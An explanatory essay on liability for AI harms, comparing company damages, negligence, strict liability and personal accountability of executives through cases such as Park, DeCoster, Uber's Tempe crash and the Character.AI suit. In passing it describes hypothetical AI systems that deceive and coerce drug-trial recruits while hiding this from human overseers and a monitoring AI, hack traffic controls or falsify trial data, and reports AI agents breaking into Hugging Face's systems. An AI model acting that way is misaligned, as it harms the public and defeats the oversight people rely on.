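Polinsky and Shavell would also let a company indemnify its staff, provided that the company and the employee together owe damages equal to the harm. The company then bears the cost if indemnified staff grow careless. They argue against raising the company's damages above the harm, because a company that pays in full is already doing what it can to control its people. They allow exceptions where higher damages might lead a company to supervise more closely, or to pay staff more so that they have more to lose. They also say that a company that sometimes escapes liability should pay more when a court holds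 it liable.

### When the damages are more than anyone can pay

This assumes the company can pay. A company that can't pay the full damages is *judgment-proof*, and the part it can't pay does nothing to deter it. *The Judgment Proof Opportunity* (Van 't Veld, Rausser and Simon, 1997) describes firms that may file for bankruptcy as soon as a major accident occurs, and are therefore unlikely to choose the right level of care or scale of business.

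Suppose a safeguard would delay a launch at a cost of $20 million and cut the chance of a $10 billion disaster from 1% to 0.5%. It would prevent $50 million of expected harm, so it is worth buying. Whether anyone buys it depends on how much they stand to lose. The table assumes strict liability and an executive who earns a $500,000 bonus for launching on time.

| Who decides | Most they could lose | Expected loss without the safeguard | Expected loss with it | Saving | What the safeguard costs them | Decision |
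|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company that can pay in full | $10 billion | $100 million | $50 million | $50 million | $20 million | Adopts it |
| Company that can pay $2 billion | $2 billion | $20 million | $10 million | $10 million | $20 million | Launches without it |
| Executive with $30 million at stake | $30 million | $300,000 | $150,000 | $150,000 | $500,000 bonus | Launches without it |
| Indemnified executive | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 | $500,000 bonus | Launches without it |

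The company that can pay damages in full gains $30 million by adopting the safeguard. It can also remove the executive's financial reason to skip the safeguard by paying the same $500,000 for a later launch that includes it, so nobody has to threaten the executive with a lawsuit.

The company with $2 billion has no such reason, so a board that cared only about money would leave the bonus alone. This safeguard pays for itself only if a company has at least $4 billion to lose, since 0.5% of $4 billion is $20 million. The executive would need $100 million at stake before the saving matched the bonus. Real boards and executives also care about their reputations and about not hurting people, so the table shows only what the threat of damages adds.

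Personal liability doesn't solve the problem of a company that can't pay for the harm it causes, because executives have far less money than companies do. Polinsky and Shavell doubted in 1993 that even a chief executive would be worth several million dollars, except perhaps at a very large corporation. Some AI founders are now worth billions, but most people who make safety decisions are not.

Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, also conclude that damages can't give an AI developer a financial reason to take proper care against harms that cost more than the company is worth. They would use liability to fill gaps until governments set safety rules, and to supplement those rules afterward.

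### Charging for near misses, or rewarding care

In reply, *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) proposed charging companies for catastrophes that nearly happened, while they can still pay. In its example, an AI system recruiting for a trial of a risky drug deceives and coerces people into joining, and hides this from its human overseers and from the AI system that monitors it. The drug does $100,000 of harm to each of 100 participants. The jury awards them that $10 million, but it also finds that deploying such a system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected cost is $2 billion, so each participant receives another $20 million in punitive damages.

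Weil's rule could change the decision of the company with $2 billion. An award for a near miss would be $100 million without the safeguard (1% of $10 billion) and $50 million with it. If a near miss were certain, the safeguard would save the company $50 million in punitive damages as well as the $10 million in the table, and the company would buy it. If the chance of a near miss were one in ten, with or without the safeguard, the saving on punitive damages would be worth only $5 million, and the total saving of $15 million would be less than the cost of the delay. A court could correct for this by multiplying the award by ten, but the award in the drug trial would then be $20 billion, which the company might be unable to pay.

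Weil acknowledges that the scheme fails if near misses are unlikely, or if the precautions that prevent small accidents do little to prevent catastrophes. Current law is another obstacle, because courts usually require malice or recklessness for punitive damages and dislike awards that are many times the compensation. The award in Weil's example is 200 times the compensation. Weil thinks state courts or legislatures could change these rules. The jury would also have to estimate the probability of a catastrophe that never happened, but Weil replies that every policy on AI risk rests on such estimates and that a jury has the advantage of seeing how the system failed.

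Weil would combine punitive damages, strict liability, and compulsory insurance, and would require more coverage for models with more dangerous capabilities. A developer could not deploy a model unless it found an insurer or raised enough capital to cover itself.

Ketan Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) prefers negligence as the main rule for foundation models, the general-purpose models behind most current AI products. One reason is that strict liability ignores benefits to outsiders. A model that finds security flaws may help thousands of organisations protect themselves, but its developer would pay for attacks that used the model and earn little from the protection. Weil would rather subsidise those benefits than excuse developers from paying for the harm.

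Ramakrishnan also argues that negligence works better than strict liability on a company that can't pay for all the damage it might cause. Suppose a developer with less than $1 trillion can choose between two ways of releasing a model. One carries a 1% chance of $1 trillion in damage, and the other is more profitable but carries a 1% chance of $5 trillion. Under strict liability, either disaster would cost the developer everything it has, so it takes the more profitable option. Under negligence, a jury might find that a developer that chose the safer release took reasonable care and owes nothing.

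A negligence rule also strengthens the incentive to buy the $20 million safeguard, but only somewhat. If courts always excused companies that had bought it, buying it would cut the $2 billion company's expected damages from $20 million to zero. That saving is twice what it would be under strict liability and equals the cost of the safeguard, so a company would need $2 billion to lose, rather than $4 billion, for the safeguard to pay for itself. A company with $1 billion would still launch without it, and so would the executive with $30 million, who would save $300,000 and forgo $500,000. Juries also make mistakes, which reduces the reward for care.

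A negligence rule might give cautious people more influence inside a company. Ramakrishnan points out that the company's general counsel could tell its leaders that good testing and safeguards offer some protection from ruinous damages. Under strict liability the lawyer couldn't make that argument, and businesspeople and programmers would make more of the decisions.

Weil's main objection to negligence is that courts ask too narrow a question. When an SUV hits a pedestrian, Weil says, a court asks whether the driver was drunk or texting, but not whether the trip was worth the risk or whether a lighter car would have done. Weil therefore expects courts to ask whether an AI company followed established safety practices, but not whether it should have built the system at all. Ramakrishnan replies that a jury can find the release itself careless, and that a developer would risk punitive damages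 by arguing that nobody could have predicted or prevented the harm. Ramakrishnan found no AI developer that had tried this defence against a claim over a model's dangerous behaviour. The developers facing such claims had all said they took reasonable precautions. This evidence is limited because the first large group of such suits began only recently.

Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that courts that regard AI as socially useful are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers under current law. He thinks negligence liability can still push companies towards stronger testing and controls, as it has in computer security.

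### What the company does not find out

A company with plenty of money can still fail to control its staff because it doesn't know what they are doing. At Larkfield, Hale never learned of Adeyemi's warning. Polinsky and Shavell note that staff may hide a mistake, or share it with a team in which nobody can say who was responsible. The company then has to penalize those it does catch even more heavily. Often the harshest penalty an employer can impose is dismissal, which matters little to a person who can quickly find another job, as an experienced AI manager probably could. Sykes was more optimistic about dismissal, because many people earn more in their current job than they could elsewhere.

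Spot checks and audits help, but a company may avoid them because supervision produces evidence for future plaintiffs even as it prevents some accidents. Kraakman credits this point to Jennifer Arlen, who made it about corporate crime in 1994. Ramakrishnan applies similar reasoning to AI developers, whose safety tests can show that they knew about a danger, exposing them to punitive damages.

Liability can encourage a riskier kind of release. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can keep logs of what users do with it. If it instead publishes the model for anyone to download, victims of a cyberattack will find it harder to prove that the attacker used that model. Under a negligence rule, the developer at least has to consider that a jury might call the open release careless. Kraakman describes mixed rules that would keep some strict liability for the harm and add a penalty for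 failing to monitor. Ramakrishnan doubts that any change to liability rules would solve the problem, and wants government bodies or neutral experts to check that developers are investigating the risks.

Harsher penalties on the whole company could make the problem worse. The legal scholars Hamdani and Klement argue that very harsh penalties on an entire professional firm, such as an accounting firm, might discourage monitoring for misconduct within it. AI companies are structured differently, so the argument may not apply to them.

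Companies can also outsource the work. An employer is usually not vicariously liable for independent contractors, and Arlen and MacLeod (2005), in *Beyond Master-Servant*, argue that this encourages organisations to hire judgment-proof contractors, who can't pay damages. Larkfield could hand its testing to a small outside firm with few assets. The warehouse owner would then have to prove that Larkfield itself had been careless, perhaps in choosing that firm.

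### Gains that arrive before the harm

Company liability has the least effect on top managers when they gain early and leave before the company has to pay. Kraakman cites a 1992 argument by Arlen and William Carney that such liability may deter little when top managers act for their own benefit, particularly if the company is heading for bankruptcy. Arlen and Carney were writing about managers who mislead investors to protect their jobs, but the timing problem also applies to launching an AI system.

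The executive in the table receives the $500,000 at launch, but a disaster might happen three years later. By then the executive may have left and sold any shares. If there is only a one-in-five chance that the executive still has the $30 million at stake, the safeguard's value to them falls from $150,000 to $30,000. The executive could still be sued personally after changing jobs, but a judgment against their old employer would no longer affect them.

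A board can reduce the problem by paying the bonus over several years and cancelling any unpaid part if the model causes serious harm. The board of a start-up with six months of cash left is unlikely to do this. The company may fail if it delays the launch, so its owners have little more to lose from an accident that bankrupts it, and the board has the same reason as the executive to go ahead.

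## The view that individuals should answer in person

An executive who leaves before a disaster can still be sued or criminally charged, but a judgment against the company wouldn't reach that person. People who want decision-makers to answer personally also doubt that a penalty on a company feels like a penalty to anyone who works there.

### The case as supporters made it in 2026

Giorgos Tsetis, who co-founded the hair-growth supplement company Nutrafol, now invests in AI companies, including Anthropic and xAI. In *No one is personally accountable for AI. This must change* (2026), he complained that corporate fines are often so small relative to an AI company's revenue that the company treats them as an ordinary expense. He added that its leaders can make billions from a decision and lose nothing of their own if it endangers the public. In late September, leaders of several large AI companies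 signed a voluntary accord at the White House on internal risk controls, independent audits and board oversight of safety. Tsetis contrasted the accord with the rules for financial reporting, under which an executive who misstates revenue to investors can be personally liable.

Tsetis's main evidence is the experience of running Nutrafol. Tsetis lost some sleep over being personally liable for a product that people swallowed, and thinks that was useful. Tsetis argues that a safety checklist covers only the tests on it, whereas a leader who is personally liable also worries about what the list leaves out, makes sure bad news arrives early, and is willing to delay a launch. This is one founder's account of their own good habits, and a careless founder might well say the same. Tsetis has also invested in the companies concerned and expects accountability to earn them public trust. The liability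 would fall on the companies' executives, not on investors like Tsetis.

Tsetis would penalise leaders who release a system they know poses serious risks, underfund safety teams or ignore their warnings, or hide problems from regulators and the public, but leaves others to decide whether the penalties should be civil or criminal. At Larkfield, such a rule would apply to Moss, who read Adeyemi's warning and refused the fix, but might not apply to Hale, who never saw the warning. A chief executive liable only for known risks has a reason to prefer short summaries, the opposite of the effect Tsetis describes at Nutrafol.

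In *If the AI executives are driving drunk, we should nail them* (2026), published on the website Resilience, the economist Dean Baker argues that prosecutors should use existing laws. He would welcome sensible regulation but doesn't trust the Trump administration to run it, or its Justice Department to bring cases in the public interest, which leaves state prosecutors and civil suits. He imagines an AI system that hacks a city's traffic controls and causes fatal crashes, one that falsifies clinical trial data so that regulators approve a dangerous drug, and one that scrambles a bank's records beyond repair.

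Existing criminal law suits the first of these better than the other two. States can charge people with manslaughter or negligent homicide when recklessness or gross carelessness kills someone, so a prosecutor in the traffic case wouldn't have to show that anyone intended a crash. Fraud and most computer crimes require a knowing or intentional act. Prosecutors also couldn't easily charge executives as accomplices. According to an analysis in Just Security, a law and policy journal, courts convict people of aiding or conspiring in another's crime only if they participated deliberately, and generative AI can do harm when no human is clearly to blame.

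A broad coalition endorsed the spirit of the 33 principles in the Future of Life Institute's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026). One principle is that executives should face criminal penalties if they are responsible for a system that causes catastrophic harm, or for the kinds of child-targeted system the signatories want banned. The principle doesn't define "responsible" or specify what the executive must have known.

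A penalty that depends on a catastrophe has the same weakness as damages that depend on one. Suppose a disaster would certainly send the executive who skipped the $20 million safeguard to prison for five years. The safeguard cuts the chance of a disaster from 1% to 0.5%, and that reduction would spare the executive about nine days of expected prison time. To give up a $500,000 bonus for that, the executive would have to value a year of freedom at $20 million. Some people might, since prison also ends careers and frightens people more than the odds justify. But conviction is never certain, and the executive may expect to have good lawyers. A penalty for the careless decision itself, whether or not anyone gets hurt, would apply much more often.

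Several legislators, including Senator Bernie Sanders, have proposed criminal penalties in AI bills. Other reformers would prosecute companies instead. Tech Policy Press' *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* proposes a new corporate offence for a reason that also applies to individuals. After OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face's systems, Hugging Face did not sue but formed a partnership with OpenAI to repair the damage. A smaller company that depends on AI developers for its business may never bring the lawsuit that is meant to discipline them, but a prosecutor can act without that lawsuit.

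### Whether AI engineers should count as professionals

Bryan Choi, a law professor who studies software safety, wants courts to examine the people who build AI systems as well as the systems themselves. According to Choi's *Negligence Liability for AI Developers*, published by Lawfare in 2024, rules that focus on the technology let engineers distance themselves from the harm they cause others. A negligence case centres on the engineers' conduct.

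Juries judge doctors and lawyers by the practices of their own professions rather than by what a reasonable person would have done. A doctor who follows an established minority school of treatment has taken enough care, even if the jury and most other doctors think the treatment is unwise. Choi calls this the customary care standard, and lawyers call claims under it malpractice claims.

In *AI Malpractice* (2024), Choi set three conditions for treating an occupation as a profession. Its members must rely on subjective judgment because the field isn't an exact science, those judgments must carry a high risk of bad outcomes, and the occupation must provide a vital service. Choi thinks ordinary software developers meet all three, but AI developers are a closer case. Much of their work is routine or follows established mathematics, but they choose learning algorithms, starting settings and some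 training data by trial and error or custom. Even competent work produces harmful systems. Choi doubted that AI was yet a vital service and compared it to aviation in the early twentieth century, when lawmakers imposed strict liability on flying.

Choi therefore recommended strict liability for the time being, and a reviewer for the law journal Jotwell agreed. Choi expected that as AI became part of ordinary life, courts would move to the professional standard where experts disagree about good practice, and to ordinary reasonable care where they agree.

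A professional standard could help defendants as much as plaintiffs. If every AI company ran its hacking tests on machines with open internet access, Moss could argue that Larkfield was following the custom of the field, and the jury would have less freedom to call the custom careless. Choi replies that experts would have to testify about the custom, which would make AI practices public, and that courts could still punish practices that are obviously unacceptable. A professional standard would also matter to the bank in Baker's example, because malpractice plaintiffs can recover purely financial losses, which courts often refuse to compensate in ordinary negligence cases.

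Choi described two ways this might work. Engineers could remain employees, and their companies would insure them and defend them in court, though companies might use independent contractors to avoid doing so. Or engineers could buy malpractice insurance, alone or in groups, as doctors do, but no insurer was selling such a policy to AI engineers when Choi wrote.

Chinmayi Sharma, a law professor at Fordham, thinks changing the standard of care will do little unless professional bodies and a professional culture change with it. Sharma (2025) would require a licence to build commercial AI products, and would have engineers write technical and ethical standards for each field and police themselves.

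Licensing would also let the profession impose a penalty that an employer can't, because an engineer who lost a licence could not simply move to a competitor.

Adeyemi, the engineer at Larkfield, was right, but the people who overruled Adeyemi might not need an engineering licence to manage a testing programme or run a company. Sharma's scheme would help in that case only if the professional culture gave Adeyemi enough standing to refuse. Choi doesn't think a licence is essential to professional status, and notes that licensing would shrink the workforce in a field where countries compete for talent. Choi also asks whether the public should trust AI developers to govern themselves when many of their most prominent figures believe self-governance cannot work.

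### Convicting executives who did not know

US food and drug law has for decades allowed courts to convict executives of violations they took no part in. In 1943 the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of Joseph Dotterweich for shipping mislabelled products. He ran a company that repackaged and resold other manufacturers' drugs, and prosecutors had not shown that he meant to break the law.

John Park was president of Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with 874 stores and about 36,000 employees. In 1970 the Food and Drug Administration wrote to Park about rodents in Acme's Philadelphia warehouse. The next year its inspectors found similar conditions in Baltimore, and when they returned in March 1972 they still found some contaminated food. Acme pleaded guilty, but Park went to trial and testified that sanitation was a job for dependable subordinates. The jury convicted him on five counts, and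 the judge fined him $50 on each.

The Supreme Court upheld the conviction by six votes to three in *United States v. Park* (1975). Under the Park doctrine, also called the responsible corporate officer doctrine, prosecutors must prove that the executive's position carried the responsibility and authority to prevent the violation or correct it promptly, and that the executive failed to do so. They don't have to prove that the executive knew of the violation. If the executive offers evidence of having been powerless to prevent it, prosecutors must disprove that beyond reasonable doubt. Park's claim that he had relied on good subordinates was weak because the Philadelphia letter had already shown that the system didn't work, and mostly the same people were in charge of sanitation in both cities.

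A rule like this would close the gap that Tsetis's knowledge test leaves open. Suppose a statute made it an offence to test an AI system's hacking skills on machines with open internet access. Hale had the authority to require isolation and approved a schedule without it, so a summary that left out the problem would be no defence. Park's offence was also complete when rodents got at the food, before any customer fell ill. A similar AI statute could punish a careless test that harmed nobody, which would overcome the nine-days problem. The statute would need a clear enough rule about how to run tests, and inspectors to find violations.

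Sentences under the doctrine have become harsher since Park's total fine of $250. Jack DeCoster owned Quality Egg, an Iowa egg producer, and his son Peter was its chief operating officer. In 2010 salmonella from the company's eggs made about 56,000 people ill. Tests of hens and barns had come back positive increasingly often since 2006, but the company had tested its eggs only once before July 2010. FDA inspectors found rodents in the buildings and manure piled to the rafters. Company employees had also bribed a federal inspector. Both DeCosters pleaded guilty as responsible officers but said they hadn't known the eggs were contaminated. The judge fined each of them $100,000 and sentenced each to three months in prison.

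In a brief filed by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, business groups objected that the Supreme Court had allowed fines for such offences but had never approved prison without proof of fault. The appeals court upheld the sentences in *United States v. DeCoster* (2016). Judge Diana Murphy reasoned that the law punished the DeCosters for their own negligent failure to prevent the outbreak, not for their employees' acts, and that three months was a relatively short sentence. In a separate opinion, Judge Raymond Gruender read *Park* as requiring negligence before an officer can go to prison for a subordinate's acts. He agreed with the result because the trial judge had found negligence. Bloomberg BNA quoted his warning that prison for vicarious liability "would raise serious due process concerns". The third judge thought the statute required proof that the DeCosters knew of the violation.

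Two of the three judges accepted prison for carelessness, so the objection that judges will not punish people without intent is only partly right. A legislator who wanted AI executives to face prison could avoid much of the constitutional argument by writing negligence into the offence, though prosecutors would then have a harder case to prove.

Prosecutors have been more reluctant than judges. In *Holding Pharmaceutical and Medical Device Executives Accountable as Responsible Corporate Officers* (2022), Daval, Avorn and Kesselheim searched court records, government press releases and legal literature for Park cases at drug and medical device companies. They found cases against 13 executives at six companies since 2000.

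| Company | Executives | What the company did | Did prosecutors allege personal involvement or knowledge? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthes | 4 | Ran an unapproved trial of bone cement, in which two patients died | Yes |
| Purdue Pharma | 3 | Misrepresented the safety of the opioid OxyContin | No |
| Acclarent | 2 | Marketed a sinus device for an unapproved use | Yes |
| Indivior | 2 | Made false safety claims about a treatment for opioid addiction | Yes |
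| K-V Pharmaceutical | 1 | Distributed morphine tablets of inconsistent size | Yes |
| A compounding pharmacy | 1 | Sold an unapproved drug on an unauthorised prescription | Yes |

Eleven of the executives pleaded guilty and juries convicted the other two. Their time in jail ranged from none to nine months, and their fines and forfeitures from nothing to $19 million. Some were barred from federal health care programmes for up to 12 years, a penalty an employer could not have imposed.

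Only the Purdue executives faced charges based purely on their positions. The law firm Skadden (2018) reviewed ten years of cases across FDA-regulated industries and also found that prosecutors had mainly pursued officers who allegedly knew of the violations. Several of those officers had first faced felony charges or threats of them. In practice, prosecutors have often used the doctrine to bring a lesser charge against people they suspected of more serious offenses.

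Companies paid far more often than their leaders did. Drug makers agreed to 105 settlements worth $11.1 billion between 1991 and 2015. Of the 16 largest after 2000, only Purdue's came with a Park conviction. According to Daval and colleagues, the government could probably also have used the Park doctrine against Elizabeth Holmes, who ran the blood-testing company Theranos. She was tried for fraud instead, and the jury convicted her of defrauding investors. She faced no personal liability for running a company that sold faulty tests, which is close to the imbalance Tsetis complained about.

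Daval and colleagues infer from the amount of serious misconduct in the industry that the threat of a Park case deters too little, if it deters at all. This inference is weaker than the misconduct counts behind it. The doctrine covers every drug company, so there are no comparable firms without it, and nobody can observe the violations that executives prevented for fear of prosecution. Their data also can't show what frequent prosecution would do. Wasserstein and Ellison (2022) disagreed with the call for more cases in *No Walk in the Park*, a response on a blog for food and drug lawyers.

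More federal cases look unlikely for now. In a May executive order, the White House (2025) described strict liability offences as "generally disfavored", told prosecutors to concentrate on people who allegedly knew their conduct was unlawful, and asked agencies to consider civil enforcement for the rest. Faegre Drinker's *Is This the Death Knell of Strict Liability Crimes*, a law firm's commentary, left open how the order would affect Park prosecutions. It does give some support to Baker's preference for state prosecutors.

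### Naming the responsible person in advance

Britain took another approach to its banks after the 2008 financial crisis, when senior bankers had often been able to blame failures on somebody else or on a committee. The Senior Managers Regime began in March 2016, and regulators later extended it to insurers and most other financial firms. Senior managers need the regulators' approval before taking the job, and each has a written statement of their responsibilities.

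If a firm breaks a regulatory rule, the regulators can fine or ban the manager responsible for that part of the business. They have to prove that the manager did not take the steps reasonably expected of someone in that position. Parliament first planned to make managers prove they had taken those steps, but dropped the idea before it took effect. A separate criminal offence, with a maximum sentence of seven years, applies to senior managers whose reckless decisions cause a bank to fail. Prosecutors won no convictions for it in its first nine years.

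The regime's main attraction for AI policy is that regulators don't have to work out after an accident who was in charge. Larkfield would have had to decide in advance whether Moss or Hale was responsible for isolating test machines. Google's Launch Review forum approves releases as a committee, but a regulator would already have the name of the person responsible on file.

Regulators have seldom fined senior managers for failing in their responsibilities. The first well-known fine, in 2018, was £642,430 against Jes Staley, the chief executive of Barclays, who had tried to find out who wrote an anonymous letter criticising a new hire. The case of TSB, another British bank, is closer to an AI launch. When TSB moved its customers to a new computer platform in April 2018, up to 1.9 million of them lost access to their accounts. Regulators fined the bank £48.65 million. In 2023 the Prudential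 Regulation Authority, which supervises banks' soundness, fined Carlos Abarca, TSB's former chief information officer, £81,620 for failing to make sure that the supplier running the platform was ready. Abarca had to pay this much smaller fine himself, because British rules forbid firms to pay such fines for their staff.

In 2020 the Prudential Regulation Authority reported that about 95% of the firms it surveyed thought the regime was improving individual behaviour. The firms were answering their own regulator about its own rules, so a negative answer would have been awkward. Even sincere answers are evidence of attitudes rather than behaviour. To find out whether named managers make fewer bad decisions, a researcher would have to compare failures, fines or customer losses with what would have happened without the regime. That is difficult because Britain also changed its rules on bankers'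 bonuses and banks' capital in the years after the crisis. Firms now have documents that allocate responsibility, but it is unknown whether these have prevented any failures.

### When the blame falls on junior staff

On March 18, 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was walking a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was supposed to watch the road and take over if the software failed. Vasquez had been streaming a television show on a phone and looked up too late.

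Other people at Uber had made choices that left Vasquez as the last safeguard. The software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but kept changing its classification of her, and its designers had not allowed for pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk. Uber had disabled Volvo's built-in emergency braking so that it would not interfere with the test software, which delayed emergency braking by a second to avoid false alarms. A few months before the crash, the company had cut the crew of each car from two to one. Five days before it, Robbie Miller, a manager in Uber's self-driving truck programme, had warned colleagues by email that the test cars were often in accidents and that some safety drivers lacked proper training.

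The National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates serious transport accidents, found that Vasquez's distraction was the probable cause. It also blamed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of drivers and inadequate safety culture. An Arizona prosecutor decided in 2019 that there was no basis for charging Uber. The next year prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation. No engineer, manager or executive faced charges. Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family within two weeks of the crash.

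Vasquez was careless, and it would be odd to excuse that because others were too. But a prosecutor could prove Vasquez's part from a video and phone records, whereas proving an engineer's or executive's part would have meant explaining months of design decisions to a jury. If prosecutors choose the easiest case, they will often charge the person closest to the accident, who usually has the least power over safety decisions.

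Corporate crime cases show a similar pattern. In a deferred prosecution agreement, prosecutors suspend a case against a company in return for payments and reforms. *Jobs and Punishment*, a study of public attitudes to white-collar crime, cites research finding that only about a third of such agreements with public companies led to charges against individuals, most of them middle-ranking or junior employees. The Justice Department changed its policy under President Obama to stress individual accountability, but the number of individual prosecutions kept falling. In 2018, only five of 21 agreements involved prosecutions of individuals.

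Supporters of personal accountability can reply that both the Park doctrine and the Senior Managers Regime select defendants by authority rather than closeness to the harm. Under either, an investigator in Tempe would have started with whoever had the power to keep a second person in the car. The rules are designed that way, but this doesn't settle who would be named. A company can assign a dangerous responsibility to a manager who has the title but no control of the budget, and TSB's board had also approved the migration for which Abarca alone paid a fine. Regulators approve each appointment, which offers some protection against this if they check whether the manager has the resources to do the job.

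### What personal exposure does to records and recruitment

Tsetis expects accountable leaders to seek out bad news, while critics expect staff who might be sued or prosecuted to stop writing things down. Both reactions are plausible, and the legal test probably determines which is more common. If managers are liable only for risks they knew about, an email like Adeyemi's is the best evidence against Moss, who has every reason to ask for a phone call instead. If managers have to show that they took reasonable steps, an executive who can produce test results, a budget request and a reason for refusing it is better off than one with no records.

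In the DeCoster case, missing records worked against the defendants. Inspectors found almost no records showing that staff had carried out Quality Egg's written salmonella plans, and the FDA concluded that the company had not followed them. But Quality Egg had also falsified safety records and lied to auditors for several years, so a rule that rewards paperwork can lead to false records as well as more careful managers. The British regime has the same weakness, and a survey can't show whether managers who document every step are actually more careful.

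The objection about recruitment is that personal liability would make safety jobs at AI companies riskier, and the people most alert to legal danger might be the first to refuse them. But in Polinsky and Shavell's model, the fine on staff raised the wage needed to attract a careful worker by only about 3%, and it made the job less attractive to the people the company didn't want.

That result depends on courts punishing careless workers more often than careful ones, and on higher pay making up for the risk that remains. An executive facing prison, a ban from the industry or a ruined reputation may not accept money as compensation. If juries also mistook bad luck for carelessness, caution would protect nobody, and the job would appeal most to people who underestimate the risk.

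British banks have complained about the regime's effect on hiring, but mainly about how long regulators take to approve candidates. In 2025 the government proposed cutting the approval deadline from three months to two. Slow approval is a real problem, but it doesn't show that careful bankers turned the jobs down. AI companies would have one advantage over banks in filling such posts, because they can offer large pay packages. But their search would be harder if, as Choi feared, a licence narrowed the pool of people allowed to apply.

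## Whether courts would hold founders, executives or engineers liable under existing law

In principle, AI executives can be held personally liable under existing law, though many proposals for personal accountability are based on the idea that they can't. American courts have long allowed injured people to sue employees, officers and directors for wrongs they personally commit, and plaintiffs have sued the founders of Character.AI, a chatbot company, and the chief executive of OpenAI. The early rulings in those suits mostly concern where and when a person can be sued, not whether anyone was careless.

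### The personal participation rule

A company's shareholders normally aren't liable for its debts. If Larkfield can't pay the warehouse owner in full, the owner normally can't collect the rest from Larkfield's shareholders. That protection doesn't cover a person's own wrongs. A delivery driver who runs a red light at work and hits a pedestrian is personally liable, and so is a manager who knowingly sends out a van with failed brakes that injures someone.

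In the leading California case, *Frances T. v. Village Green Owners Association* (1986), a condominium owner put up extra outdoor lighting after a burglary, and the association's board ordered her to disconnect it. Because of the wiring, she also had to cut the power to her original outside lights. That night an intruder entered her home in the dark, then assaulted and robbed her. She sued the association and its directors.

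The California Supreme Court allowed her negligence claims to go ahead against both. The court held that directors aren't liable just for sitting on a board, but are liable if they authorised, directed or took part in the careless conduct. They can also be liable if they knew, or reasonably should have known, that a hazard under their control could injure the plaintiff, and carelessly failed to act. In either case, the plaintiff must prove that a prudent person who knew what the director knew would have acted differently.

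Moss, who read the warning about the open test machines and refused the fix, fits this legal test well. Hale approved the schedule without knowing of the problem, so the owner would have to argue that any chief executive who approves a hacking test should ask whether the machines are connected to the internet. That argument became easier to make in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's models got into Hugging Face's systems and AI executives could read about it.

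The rule is weaker when the victim has lost only money. In *United States Liability Insurance Co. v. Haidinger-Hayes* (1970), the same court refused to hold a company president personally liable to an insurer for setting its premiums too low. It observed that courts had mostly limited this kind of personal liability to cases of physical injury. A bank with scrambled records would have a harder time suing an engineer than the owner of spoiled medicines would, because spoiled medicines are at least physical damage.

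### What an engineer owes to strangers

Taking part in a bad decision doesn't make a person liable to a victim to whom they owed no duty of care. Under the *Restatement of Agency*, a summary of the law that American courts often follow, employees who breach a duty to their employer are not liable to outsiders for that reason alone. The outsider has to show that the employee also owed them a duty. Drivers plainly owe one to pedestrians, but it is less clear that an engineer who configures a network, and may never deal with anyone outside the company, owes one to the people harmed.

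Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, its founders Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, and Google after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide in February 2024 following months of intense conversations with Character.AI's chatbots. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (M.D. Fla., May 21, 2025), Judge Anne Conway applied a Florida rule that anyone who creates a foreseeable risk to others must take care if they are in a position to control the risk. Conway found that Garcia had alleged enough to meet this rule, because the defendants allegedly knew the dangers when they released the app and could control them.

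Conway treated the defendants as a group, so the ruling doesn't settle what duties a founder has, let alone a salaried engineer. The condition about control would still distinguish sensibly between the people at Larkfield, since Moss could stop the test while Adeyemi could only ask for a delay, and did. An engineer who connected the machines to the internet by mistake and told nobody would be in a worse legal position than either Adeyemi or Hale.

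California has a closer precedent for designers. In *Beacon Residential Community Association v. Skidmore, Owings & Merrill* (2014), its Supreme Court held that the principal architects of a residential building owed a duty of care to later buyers of the homes, who had never hired them. The court limited the duty to architects who weren't working under other designers. By analogy, the person who leads the design of a safeguard might owe a duty that a junior colleague does not. But the defendants were architecture firms, and the people they could harm were the buyers of particular homes. An escaped AI agent could harm almost anyone with a computer, and courts hesitate to make individuals liable to so many people.

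Strict product liability is a poor fit for individuals. Florida follows the *Restatement of Torts*, which imposes it on those in the business of selling a defective product, and a salaried engineer does not sell the product. Conway held that Character.AI counted as a product where Garcia complained about the app's design, such as the lack of age checks, but not where she complained about ideas the characters expressed. That holding helps with claims against the company.

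Some California courts extend strict product liability beyond sellers to defendants who benefited directly from a product's sale, played an integral part in bringing it to market and could influence how it was made or distributed. A founder with a large shareholding arguably meets all three conditions. However, courts developed that test for businesses, and extending it to founders would remove much of the protection that incorporation gives them. A plaintiff suing an individual would therefore probably have to prove negligence, which means proving what that person did and knew.

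### The founders of Character.AI

Shazeer and De Freitas worked on a chatbot model called LaMDA at Google, which declined to release it on safety grounds, according to Garcia's complaint. They left in 2021 to start Character.AI. In August 2024, Google agreed to a $2.7 billion deal to license the company's technology and rehired them both.

Their first defence was that a Florida court had no power over them. A person can always be sued in their home state, but a court elsewhere generally needs a link between the state and the person's own conduct. Garcia's lawyers conceded that neither Florida's statute on out-of-state defendants nor the Constitution's due process clause gave the court that power directly. They relied instead on the *alter ego* theory, under which a court ignores the separation between a company and its owner. Florida allows this only if the owner dominated the company so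 completely that it had no independent existence, used the corporate form for fraud or another improper purpose, and injured the plaintiff by doing so.

Alter ego liability is much harder to prove than personal participation. It makes the owner liable for everything the company did, while the participation rule makes people liable only for their own part and does not disregard the company's separate legal existence.

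Conway found that some allegations "conceivably could support an alter-ego theory". Garcia had alleged that the founders personally coded much of the model, directed the staff, set up the company to get round Google's safety rules and left behind a "shell of a company" when they returned to Google. The founders hadn't submitted evidence about the alter-ego theory because the complaint never used the phrase "alter ego". Conway denied their motions but allowed them to refile after Garcia's lawyers had 90 days to gather evidence about jurisdiction.

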